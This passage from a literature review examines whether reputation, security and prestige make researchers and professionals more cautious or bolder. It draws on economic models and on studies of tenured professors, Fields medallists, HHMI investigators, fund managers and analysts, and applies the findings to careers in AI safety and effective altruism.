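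This is compatible with the other paper because the two measure different things. Lukyanov and Vlasova ask how promising a project must look to the expert, while Lukyanov asks whether a project of ordinary promise is worth trying. In the example, the established person needs a 57% chance of success, which is exactly the chance an ordinary project of theirs has.

Lukyanov then makes the stronger claim that the shape of reputation's value also determines whether caution grows as reputation rises, but the proof doesn't support this. Suppose the value of a reputation is its square root, scaled so that certain competence is worth 100. A risky project lowers the newcomer's average value from 70.7 to 69.9, and the established person's from 94.87 to 94.82. The newcomer loses about 18 times as much because a single result changes an uncertain reputation much more. Diminishing returns could therefore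 make newcomers more cautious than established people. For people with the highest reputations to be the most cautious, the value curve has to bend sharply near the top, as it does at the 85% threshold.

Lukyanov's most surprising result is that making failures more visible makes well-regarded people less cautious. This depends on an unusual meaning of "visible". In the model, a visible failure stays on the person's record but their career continues, while any other failure ends the career and leaves them with nothing. If every failure is visible, a risky project is worth 90 to an established person, the same as a safe one. If only half are, the risky project is worth 72.

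In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, an expert whose result nobody sees keeps their old reputation. If half of the established person's failures were hidden like this, and observers didn't become suspicious, a risky project would be worth slightly more than 91, so they would want failures hidden. Hiding can encourage risk for some kinds of failure and discourage it for others. A weekend project that nobody heard about leaves its author's reputation unchanged. A founder whose organisation folds after two years, with nothing to show an employer, is closer to Lukyanov's case. An incubator that treats a well-reasoned closure as respectable makes such failures more visible in Lukyanov's sense, which should encourage risk.

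Lukyanov applies the idea to Registered Reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study based on its design, before anyone knows the results. The model predicts that after a journal adopts them, well-known authors will increase their share of risky studies more than others do, and that a smaller proportion of those risky studies will succeed.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, also model the people who carry out the expert's advice, who work harder for an expert they trust. A surgeon's patients, for example, may do their exercises more faithfully if the surgeon is famous. Suppose a project needs a good idea to succeed, and half-hearted work halves its chance of success. If the established person's project fails after others worked half-heartedly, the person's reputation falls only to 88%, because poor execution may be to blame. If everyone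 worked hard, it falls to 84%. A success raises it to 95% in both cases. A failure is therefore stronger evidence against an expert whom people trust, because they work harder on that expert's projects.

That still doesn't explain caution, because hard work also makes success more likely, and the average stays at 90%. Lukyanov and Vlasova therefore assume that the value of reputation is convex, meaning that each extra point is worth more than the last, and conclude that better-regarded experts demand stronger evidence. But Lukyanov found that people like gambles when the value of reputation is convex. In their outline of the proof, Lukyanov and Vlasova describe convexity as "diminishing returns", which is the opposite. Later in the paper, they use convexity in the normal way, to argue that experts take more risks when others can monitor how hard everyone worked. Their point that failures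 are more telling is sound, but their conclusion about caution needs a better argument.

The paper also considers an expert whom nobody consults once their reputation falls below a certain level. An expert close to that level may take more risk ("gamble for resurrection") if success would restore enough of their reputation, or may become more careful if it wouldn't.

None of the three papers tests its predictions on data, but they do propose tests. In hospitals, on-call rotas assign patients to surgeons more or less at random, so a researcher could check whether surgeons with better records are less willing to operate on similar patients.

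### When nobody can see how hard someone worked

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) points out that when a project fails, the scientist may have tried something difficult or may not have worked very hard. People who hand out jobs and prizes usually see only the publications, so they can't tell which it was. Scientists may therefore avoid risk regardless of how highly people already think of them.

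A scientific community that wants its members to work hard has to give greater rewards to those who publish than to those who don't. This penalises failure and so discourages risky projects. The community could restore the balance by rewarding great discoveries much more than ordinary ones, but then a scientist's livelihood would depend heavily on luck, which most people dislike. Gross and Bergstrom assume that scientists set their own customs for who gets credit, and argue that the resulting compromise leaves rewards fairly even and research too safe.

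In the paper's numerical example, a project's risk is the chance that it yields nothing publishable even with full effort. Riskier projects are worth more when they succeed, and the average value of a success equals the risk. A project with a 50% risk succeeds half the time and is worth 0.5 on average when it does, so its overall average is 0.25, the highest possible. With a 20% risk, the overall average is only 0.16. Under the rewards scientists would choose for themselves, they take risks below 50%, put in less than full effort, and produce about 0.203 on average, nearly a fifth below the maximum. A planner who cared mainly about discoveries could get 0.25 by rewarding the biggest results far more, but the scientists would be worse off.

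If everyone could see effort, the community could give everyone who worked hard the same reward whatever they found, and they would have no reason to avoid risk, even if nobody could tell how risky their projects were. Gross and Bergstrom prove that hidden effort leads people to take too little risk, but their proof covers only the case where effort affects the chance of publishing and not the quality of what is published. For the more realistic case, where effort also affects quality, they give another numerical example with the same result but say they can't rule out exceptions.

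Calibrated references give people in AI safety some protection when a project fails. A mentor can tell a future employer that the fellow did excellent work even though the project failed. A funder without such a reference sees only that the last grant produced no paper. Gross and Bergstrom note that funders who ask for risky proposals often also ask what an applicant produced with earlier grants, which discourages risk. They think this may be a reasonable compromise when funders can check only outputs.

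They are also less sure than Lukyanov that Registered Reports encourage boldness. The format protects a scientist from an unlucky result, but other scientists must approve the design in advance and may turn down an idea that only its author believes in.

The model assumes that all scientists are alike and that each does a single project, so it can't directly show how standing affects risk-taking. It may even imply that standing makes people bolder, because someone already known to be hard-working has less need to prove it with a steady supply of papers.

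### Length of career and place in the hierarchy

Caution can also mean refusing to change course. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes repeated investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, the manager overreacts to new information. Later, the manager changes the investments too little when new evidence arrives, because a large change would suggest that the earlier decisions were poor. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the rewards, so it avoids the difficulties in the three recent papers.

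An "old-timer" of this kind may still be doing risky work. A researcher who has spent ten years on a speculative approach to AI safety, and won't drop it when the evidence turns against it, fits Prendergast and Stole's description. Halac and Kremer describe a related problem, in which a manager delays quitting a failed project because admitting the failure would hurt their reputation. To detect either problem, it would be better to measure how quickly people abandon ideas that aren't working than to count how many established people work on unusual ideas.

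Sociologists predict instead that people in the middle of a hierarchy conform the most. Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman set out the modern version of this theory in 2001. They argued that people at the top can break conventions and still be accepted, and people at the bottom have little to lose, while people in the middle could still rise or fall. In their data, middle-status law firms in Silicon Valley were the least likely to open a family law practice, which carries little prestige, and middle-status investment analysts were the least likely to advise clients to sell a share.

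*Middle-status conformity revisited* (Prato, Kypraios and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the theory applies only under fairly narrow conditions. The people at the top must feel secure, while the people in the middle must still be able to lose status. Those at the bottom need another audience to turn to, or they will conform even more in the hope of acceptance. Thresholds produce a similar pattern, in which the established person at 90% is careful, while the one at 97% and the newcomer are both free to take risks.

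Prato and colleagues tested a variation of the theory on conductors of American symphony orchestras between 1918 and 1969. German and Austrian conductors had high status because of where they came from, regardless of their own achievements. Among them, those in the middle conformed most, as the theory predicts, but among all other conductors those in the middle conformed least. Prato and colleagues think that conductors without the inherited status never felt secure, so even the most successful were careful not to endanger their position. The comparison with AI safety is loose, because people aren't born with a degree from a famous university, but it suggests that a self-taught researcher with an excellent record might be more careful than a less accomplished colleague from Oxford.

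Even people with secure standing can't break every convention. Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman (2013), in *Betrayal as Market Barrier*, studied prestigious corporate law firms in Boston. These firms could take on family law without much trouble, but their corporate clients strongly disapproved if they represented individuals in personal injury cases, because the clients saw this as siding with the enemy. High standing in AI safety might likewise protect someone who pursues an eccentric idea, but not someone whose colleagues think they have changed sides.

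### What each model predicts

| Model | Who is most cautious | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | People just above a level they need to keep | More risk-taking once their position is secure |
| *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* | The best regarded | They propose fewer risky projects, and more of those succeed |
| *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* | Depends on what reputation is worth | When careers survive failure, the well regarded take more risks and succeed at fewer of them |
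| *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* | The best regarded | They also lose more reputation after each failure |
| Gross and Bergstrom | Anyone whose effort others can't see | More risk-taking where colleagues can vouch for effort |
| Prendergast and Stole | People far into a career or project | Newcomers overreact to new evidence, and veterans react too little |
| Middle-status conformity | The middle, if the top is secure | More unconventional choices at the top and bottom |

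Comparing senior and junior people can't show which of these is right. Suppose senior researchers start fewer risky projects and succeed at a larger share of them. Lukyanov and Vlasova would predict that, but it could also happen because experience had taught senior researchers to recognise hopeless ideas. Senior people also differ from junior ones in age, workload and family commitments. A convincing test would compare what people worked on before and after their standing or security changed for reasons unrelated to their ability.

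## Evidence on risk-taking after people gain standing

Researchers have tested predictions like these mostly on scientists and people in finance, because both leave public records. A professor's papers and a fund manager's holdings show their choices from year to year, and researchers can often find out what happened to their careers afterwards. Few people in effective altruism or AI safety leave records as easy to compare.

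### Why comparing senior and junior people misleads

Suppose 200 people enter a field, half of them bold and half cautious, and none of them ever changes. Employers like steady output, so 60 of the cautious people and 20 of the bold ones get senior posts. A quarter of the senior people are then bold, compared with half of the newcomers. An observer might wrongly conclude that promotion makes people timid.

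Selection can also work the other way. Sam Bankman-Fried gained his standing from a very risky business that seemed to be succeeding. In a field where long shots are the quickest way to the top, the people at the top will include many who took big risks and got lucky, so standing will appear to make people reckless even if it doesn't.

Following the same people over time avoids both mistakes, but their age, savings and family commitments may change along with their standing. Savings make risks easier to take and dependants make them harder, so it isn't clear whether the estimated effect of standing will be too high or too low. The usual remedy is to compare their change in risk-taking with that of similar people who didn't gain standing over the same years.

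Luck can also make researchers' work seem to get worse after a promotion. Suppose every researcher has a 50% chance of writing a famous paper in any five-year period, and a university promotes only people who have just written one. All of the promoted researchers had a famous paper in the five years before promotion, but only about half will have one in the five years after. This happens because the university picked them just after a lucky period, even though their chances never changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can affect any study of people who have just won something.

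### What professors do after tenure

American universities typically give new professors a fixed number of years to prove themselves, then either dismiss them or grant them tenure, which is close to a job for life. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015. It compares the papers each person published in the five years before tenure with those from the five years after.

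The clearest result is that people's publication output rose steeply before tenure and usually peaked the year before it. Output then stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Hardly anyone stopped publishing altogether. The turning point came at tenure whether people got there six years after their PhD or 14, so age doesn't explain it. People from similar PhD programmes who had moved to Europe or joined US government laboratories showed no such turning point.

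Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty by looking at which journals each paper cited together. A pair of journals scored below zero if papers cited the two together less often than expected by chance. They counted a paper as novel if at least a tenth of the journal pairs in its reference list scored below zero, and as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year.

After tenure, academics' work became more novel and less often highly cited. Their most novel paper tended to come after tenure and their most cited paper before it. Novelty still rose when Tripodi and colleagues ranked each paper only against others from the same subfield and year, so the rise wasn't just a trend across science as a whole.

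The change in novelty is small, however. Within a subfield, a researcher's papers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel after tenure than before. At about three papers a year, roughly the sample average, that is one extra novel paper every 21 years. The difference shrinks to 0.7 points among papers in the same journal, so much of the shift accompanied a change in where researchers published.

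The timing also leaves it unclear whether tenure led to more novel work. The trend in the number of papers changed direction sharply at tenure, but novelty rose gradually, with no obvious break. Growing experience or more collaborators could produce a gradual rise even if tenure had no effect. Tripodi and colleagues describe the link between tenure and novelty as a correlation, and their comparisons with people outside the tenure system mainly concern how much people published.

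They see more novelty and fewer hits as consistent with riskier research. But riskier projects should produce more great successes as well as more failures, unless they were poor gambles. Fewer hits could equally mean that people worked less hard. The drop could also be regression to the mean, since everyone in the sample got tenure and universities tend to grant it to people who have recently done well. A cut-off at the top 5% can't show whether enormous successes became more common.

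The evidence on research topics is easier to interpret. In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic and about one-third dropped an old one, but almost none dropped all their old topics. Among professors who took up a new topic, papers on that topic were more often hits than papers that continued an old one. Professors seem to explore by adding a project to their existing work, which is much less risky for them personally than changing fields completely.

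This evidence gives little support to the idea that tenure makes researchers bold. It also counts against the fear that people who have spent years avoiding risk to get a secure job will keep becoming more conventional once they have it.

### Security and prestige

Tenure mostly gives people security. It adds only some esteem, because most of a professor's senior colleagues have tenure too. A major prize brings far more esteem but adds little security, because the winner could probably have found a secure post anyway.

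Security and prestige could affect risk-taking differently. In the threshold model, security removes the level of reputation that people must stay above to keep their jobs. Prestige may lift them safely above that level, but it also gives them more to lose. The effect of one therefore can't be inferred from the effect of the other. People in AI safety can easily have one without the other. The well-known founder of an admired organisation may depend on a grant that runs out next year, while an unknown engineer at a large company may have years of savings.

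### Fields medallists

Every four years, the Fields Medal goes to two to four mathematicians aged 40 or under. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders, heavily cited mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not the Fields Medal.

Chance played a large part in deciding who won a medal and who remained a contender. The number of medals depended partly on how much money was in the fund, and the age limit could exclude someone by days. According to a newspaper obituary, Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won if he had been born three weeks and a day later. This makes the contenders a much better comparison group than ordinary mathematicians. Because Borjas and Doran chose contenders whose early work had also been outstanding, regression to the mean should affect both groups about equally.

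Both groups published about 3.4 papers a year before age 40. From 40 to 59, the medallists published 1.2 fewer a year than the contenders. After allowing for age, calendar year and differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran estimate that the medal reduced output by 20% to 24%.

The medallists also began to work on unfamiliar subjects. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields. Borjas and Doran took each mathematician's two most common early fields, added up to 15 closely related fields for each, and counted all others as distant. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were in distant fields. Afterwards, the share rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists. Since the contenders' share rose by five points without a medal, about 15 points of the medallists' 20-point rise can be attributed to winning. Estimates with more controls range from 16 to 21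 points.

A paper in a distant field took about a fifth of a year longer to prepare, which Borjas and Doran calculate would account for about half of the fall in output. Exploring also didn't bring more great successes by conventional measures. Relative to contenders, medallists became 15.6 percentage points less likely to have a year in which their papers were among the most cited 0.5% in mathematics, and 5.3 points more likely to have a year in which nobody cited their papers.

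Citations may not measure what was valuable about this work. Stephen Smale, who won the medal for work in pure mathematics, went on to study oscillators such as pendulums and springs. A young physicist thought this absurd, because physics students study oscillators early in their training. Smale's work on them became part of the mathematical foundation of chaos theory. Borjas and Doran argue that his earlier achievements had protected him from any real loss of prestige. They name two other medallists who helped to turn distant subjects into mathematics, René Thom and David Mumford, but no contenders who did. All three medallists are well known because their explorations succeeded, so these examples don't show how often such moves succeed.

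This is the best evidence that prestige can free people to explore. It also shows that projects can become more adventurous while the person takes on less personal risk, since a medallist keeps the medal even if three years of work on biology come to nothing. Borjas and Doran suggest that some of the new work may have been a form of consumption, which the medallists did because they enjoyed it and their position now allowed it. Importance was not necessarily the reason they chose their new subjects. A funder who gives a famous researcher complete freedom might therefore get a breakthrough, or might pay for work that the researcher enjoys but that matters little.

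Few people in AI safety have anything like a Fields medallist's reputation, and many need computing time and staff for their research. Borjas and Doran warn that in fields where research needs such resources, a prize might raise output by bringing in money. A study of the John Bates Clark Medal in economics found that winners published more afterwards, but Borjas and Doran think this may be partly because the medal committee could predict whose research was about to flourish.

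### Funding that tolerates failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds selected biomedical scientists in the US for long periods and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, has shorter review cycles and asks for more definite plans. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. After their appointment, the HHMI investigators produced 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations than would otherwise be expected. They also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than any they had written before the appointment.

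Risk-taking should produce both more hits and more flops, so this result is better evidence of boldness than the rise in novelty after tenure, which came with fewer hits. Both groups of scientists already had high standing, so the study shows less about gaining a reputation than about what people with good reputations do when their funder can wait for results.

HHMI tries to pick people who are about to do remarkable work, and no statistical comparison can capture everything its judges knew about them. An appointment also brings prestige and generous funding, so tolerance of failure may not explain the whole effect. A post on the science blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and argues that the model is unlikely to expand much beyond the narrow elite HHMI serves. An AI safety funder that copied the model for a few dozen proven researchers would be closer to the original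 than one that offered every newcomer five years of freedom.

Later work on the NIH suggests why freedom from frequent reviews might matter. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard laboratory grant between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways:

- whether the results were extreme, either breakthroughs or complete failures;
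- whether the work disrupted existing knowledge instead of consolidating it;
- how far the scientist had moved from earlier work;
- how much the work stood out from what others in the field were studying.

By each measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth. The gap was 4 to 11 percentage points, or about 10% to 24% of the renewal rate, and it was larger for novice investigators. This suggests that standing partly protects scientists who take risks, and that junior people who play safe may do so because they understand how reviewers will treat them.

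These results come from ordinary records, not an experiment. Azoulay and Greenblatt also judged a grant's riskiness by what it had produced, so reviewers may sometimes have been reacting to failure rather than to the risk taken. The riskier grants that the NIH renewed later produced work that was cited more often in patents, which is some reason to think the penalty was too harsh.

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novel research was renewed more often but risky research less often. Novel research isn't always risky, since a project can combine unusual subjects and still be almost certain to yield a paper. Conventional experiments can also easily fail. This is another reason for caution about the tenure study, which measured novelty and had to infer risk.

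It may also help to explain why tenure makes so little difference. Tenure protects a biologist's job but not the laboratory, which needs new grants every few years. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by the Fast Grants programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them. They mentioned more ambitious programmes, new topics, and ideas that others expected to fail. People don't always use freedom as they say they would, but the answer fits the HHMI result. For a researcher at an AI safety non-profit, a permanent contract may provide little freedom if the non-profit has to satisfy a funder every year.

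### Fund managers

Financial firms can measure performance within months, and they dismiss people often enough for researchers to study why. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, studied 453 people who each ran a US share fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted managers as terminated if they lost the fund and then either disappeared from the industry or moved to a smaller fund. About 15.5% were terminated each year.

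Chevalier and Ellison estimated how much more likely termination became when a manager was bolder than others running similar funds. They measured boldness partly by how unusual the fund's mix of industries was, and partly by how far from average its unsystematic risk was, meaning the part of its ups and downs that doesn't follow the market. The table shows the effect of being one standard deviation bolder on the chance of termination, in percentage points.

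| Manager's age and result | Unusual mix of industries | Unusual level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 35, did worse than the market | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| 35, did better than the market | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| 45, did worse than the market | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| 45, did better than the market | +0.4 | −2.2 |

Only the three largest figures are statistically significant. They suggest that a 35-year-old who made a bold bet was in much more danger if it failed and no safer if it succeeded. At 45, the danger from failure was smaller, and success might have helped.

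Chevalier and Ellison found that younger fund managers took less risk. A manager ten years older than average held about 7% more unsystematic risk, and one ten years younger deviated about 11% less from the usual mix of industries. This contradicts Prendergast and Stole's prediction that newcomers will be bold and veterans stubborn. Chevalier and Ellison note that young managers in that model already know how good they are and want to show it, whereas young fund managers probably find out at the same time as their bosses.

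These differences are modest, and age is only a rough guide to standing. The selection problem also remains, because the study compares older managers with younger ones. Anyone still running a fund at 55 has survived many rounds of dismissals, perhaps because some early gambles succeeded.

*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* (2011) comes closer to measuring standing, because it compares managers by their recent performance against their peers. Managers who were far ahead or far behind took more risk afterwards than those in the middle. Those far ahead were unlikely to be dismissed, while those far behind were likely to lose their jobs and may have hoped that a lucky gamble would save them. Other things equal, though, managers took less risk when they were more likely to lose their jobs. The overall pattern resembles middle-status conformity, although the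 status a manager gains from a good year on the stock market is much shorter-lived than a law firm's reputation.

### Analysts and newsletter writers

Analysts who forecast company profits show a similar pattern to fund managers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after forecasts that were far from the consensus but no less accurate. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, and an earlier version of the study found that they tended to publish after their older colleagues.

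Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, confirmed that experienced analysts were bolder, as were analysts with a record of accuracy and those at larger brokerages. Working for a large employer is a kind of credential, so this is some evidence that people with better credentials depart from the consensus more often. But accuracy, experience and a job at a big firm may all be signs of skill, and analysts with better information ought to disagree with the crowd more often, however they feel about their careers.

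The main contrary result comes from investment newsletters. *Herding among investment newsletters* (Graham, 1999) tested whether newsletter writers followed the recommendations of Value Line, a prominent investment advisory service. Writers with high reputations were more likely to follow them, which supports the idea behind reputational conservatism that people with a good name have more to protect. Writers of low ability were also more likely to follow them.

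Perhaps the studies disagree because experience offers a security that prestige does not. Experienced analysts and fund managers were less likely to be fired for being bold. A newsletter writer with a strong reputation can still lose subscribers after a few bad calls, and a bad call may draw less blame if Value Line made it too. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

In both finance and AI safety, junior people worry about what a small number of employers think of them. But a fund manager's bold bet soon makes or loses money, while an AI safety employer may see only that a researcher has rejected the usual approach. Unconventional work could therefore be riskier for junior people in AI safety than in finance, and safer for eminent people, whose mistakes may never come to light.

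### "Status handcuffs" in effective altruism

Ozzie Gooen, a researcher long active in effective altruism, argued in *Reflections on “Status Handcuffs” over one’s career* that standing could hold people back in another way, because early success makes it hard to take a step down. Someone who has managed a small team may need to become an intern to learn a new subject, but find this embarrassing. Being between jobs can feel more respectable than taking a junior role, because it leaves room for an excuse.

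Gooen thought effective altruism made the problem worse because funders are eager to attract new people, while there are few senior posts for those who came earlier. The rest may have to work alongside or under younger people. He believed this could happen to people between 22 and 35, much sooner than in a large company. It seemed to him that many longstanding members were either doing very well or "kind of lost", and that many of the second group had stopped doing much effective work. He thought he was at risk too. He would have liked to be content doing the humblest job for the most junior person, but feared that he would come to resent it and burn out.

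A person in status handcuffs turns down useful work because of the title that comes with it, whereas the cautious expert in the economic models keeps working but picks safe projects.

One reader found the idea intuitive but hadn't noticed it happening much, and asked Gooen whether he knew of many cases with confidence. Gooen didn't give a number. He was sure that very few of the people he had in mind were busy with private projects, but unsure how many had burned out, or how to distinguish burnout from a lack of high-status work. He guessed that they would feel angry or depressed and wouldn't say they had lost status. He may well be right, but that makes the theory hard to test, because almost any unhappy departure would fit it.

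Other readers thought employers were at least partly responsible. One, who had joined the movement after a career elsewhere, argued that an organisation that can offer an experienced manager only a graduate's job is wasting that person's skills. The same reader had been told they seemed overqualified for a role. Another had faced interviewers who wanted a special justification for moving to a lower title. This reader suspected that some employers had rejected them because of the move, though probably more often outside effective altruism than within it.

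Two people's experiences can't show how common this is. But if employers treat a step down as a bad sign, refusing one is a sensible response to the job market and need not reflect vanity. Employers could then solve much of the problem by asking applicants why they want the job and believing a good answer.

In a further reply, a commenter blamed inflated titles. Small organisations sometimes call someone a director for work that a larger one would give to a coordinator, so the natural next job looks like a demotion. But the commenter had taken a cut in both pay and title to change careers, and knew others who had done the same.

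The studies of scientists also suggest that people can become beginners in a subject without giving up their positions. Smale could work on elementary physics without becoming a student again, and most tenured professors who took up a new topic kept an old one. An AI safety organisation could offer its senior staff something similar, such as six months on an unfamiliar problem with their old jobs held open. Neither Smale's case nor the professors' shows that people would be as willing to give up a title.

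Gooen and his readers relied on personal impressions, but researchers could test the idea with career histories. They could compare people who left senior posts in effective altruism five years ago with people of similar age who left junior posts, looking at how long they went without work and what they did next. Fellowships could run a better test of whether credentials change risk-taking. MATS, for example, could follow applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed, and ask judges to rate how unusual their later projects were without knowing who got in.

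### How the findings compare

Most of these results form a more consistent pattern when sorted by security than by prestige. Graham's result is the clearest exception, and managers who performed very poorly also took more risk despite being in danger of dismissal. The entries on security are partly inferred, since only some of the studies measured it.

| Evidence | Kind of standing | Security | Direction of change | Who was compared |
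|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripodi and colleagues | Tenure | Much higher | Slightly more novel work, fewer hits | The same professors before and after |
| Borjas and Doran | A very prestigious prize | Probably high already | Far more work in distant fields, fewer hits | Medallists and contenders |
| Azoulay and colleagues | A prestigious long-term appointment | Higher | More hits and more flops | Similar scientists with different funders |
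| Chevalier and Ellison | Greater age | Higher | Slightly more risk | Older and younger managers |
| *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* | Very good recent results | Higher | More risk | Managers with good, middling and poor results |
| Hong and colleagues | Experience | Higher | Bolder forecasts | Experienced and inexperienced analysts |
| Clement and Tse | Experience, accuracy and a large employer | Probably higher | Bolder forecasts | Analysts with different records |
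| Graham | High reputation | Probably little changed | More conformity | Writers with high and low reputations |
| *Reflections on “Status Handcuffs” over one’s career* | Early success in the movement | Often low | Less willingness to step down | Nobody; personal impressions |
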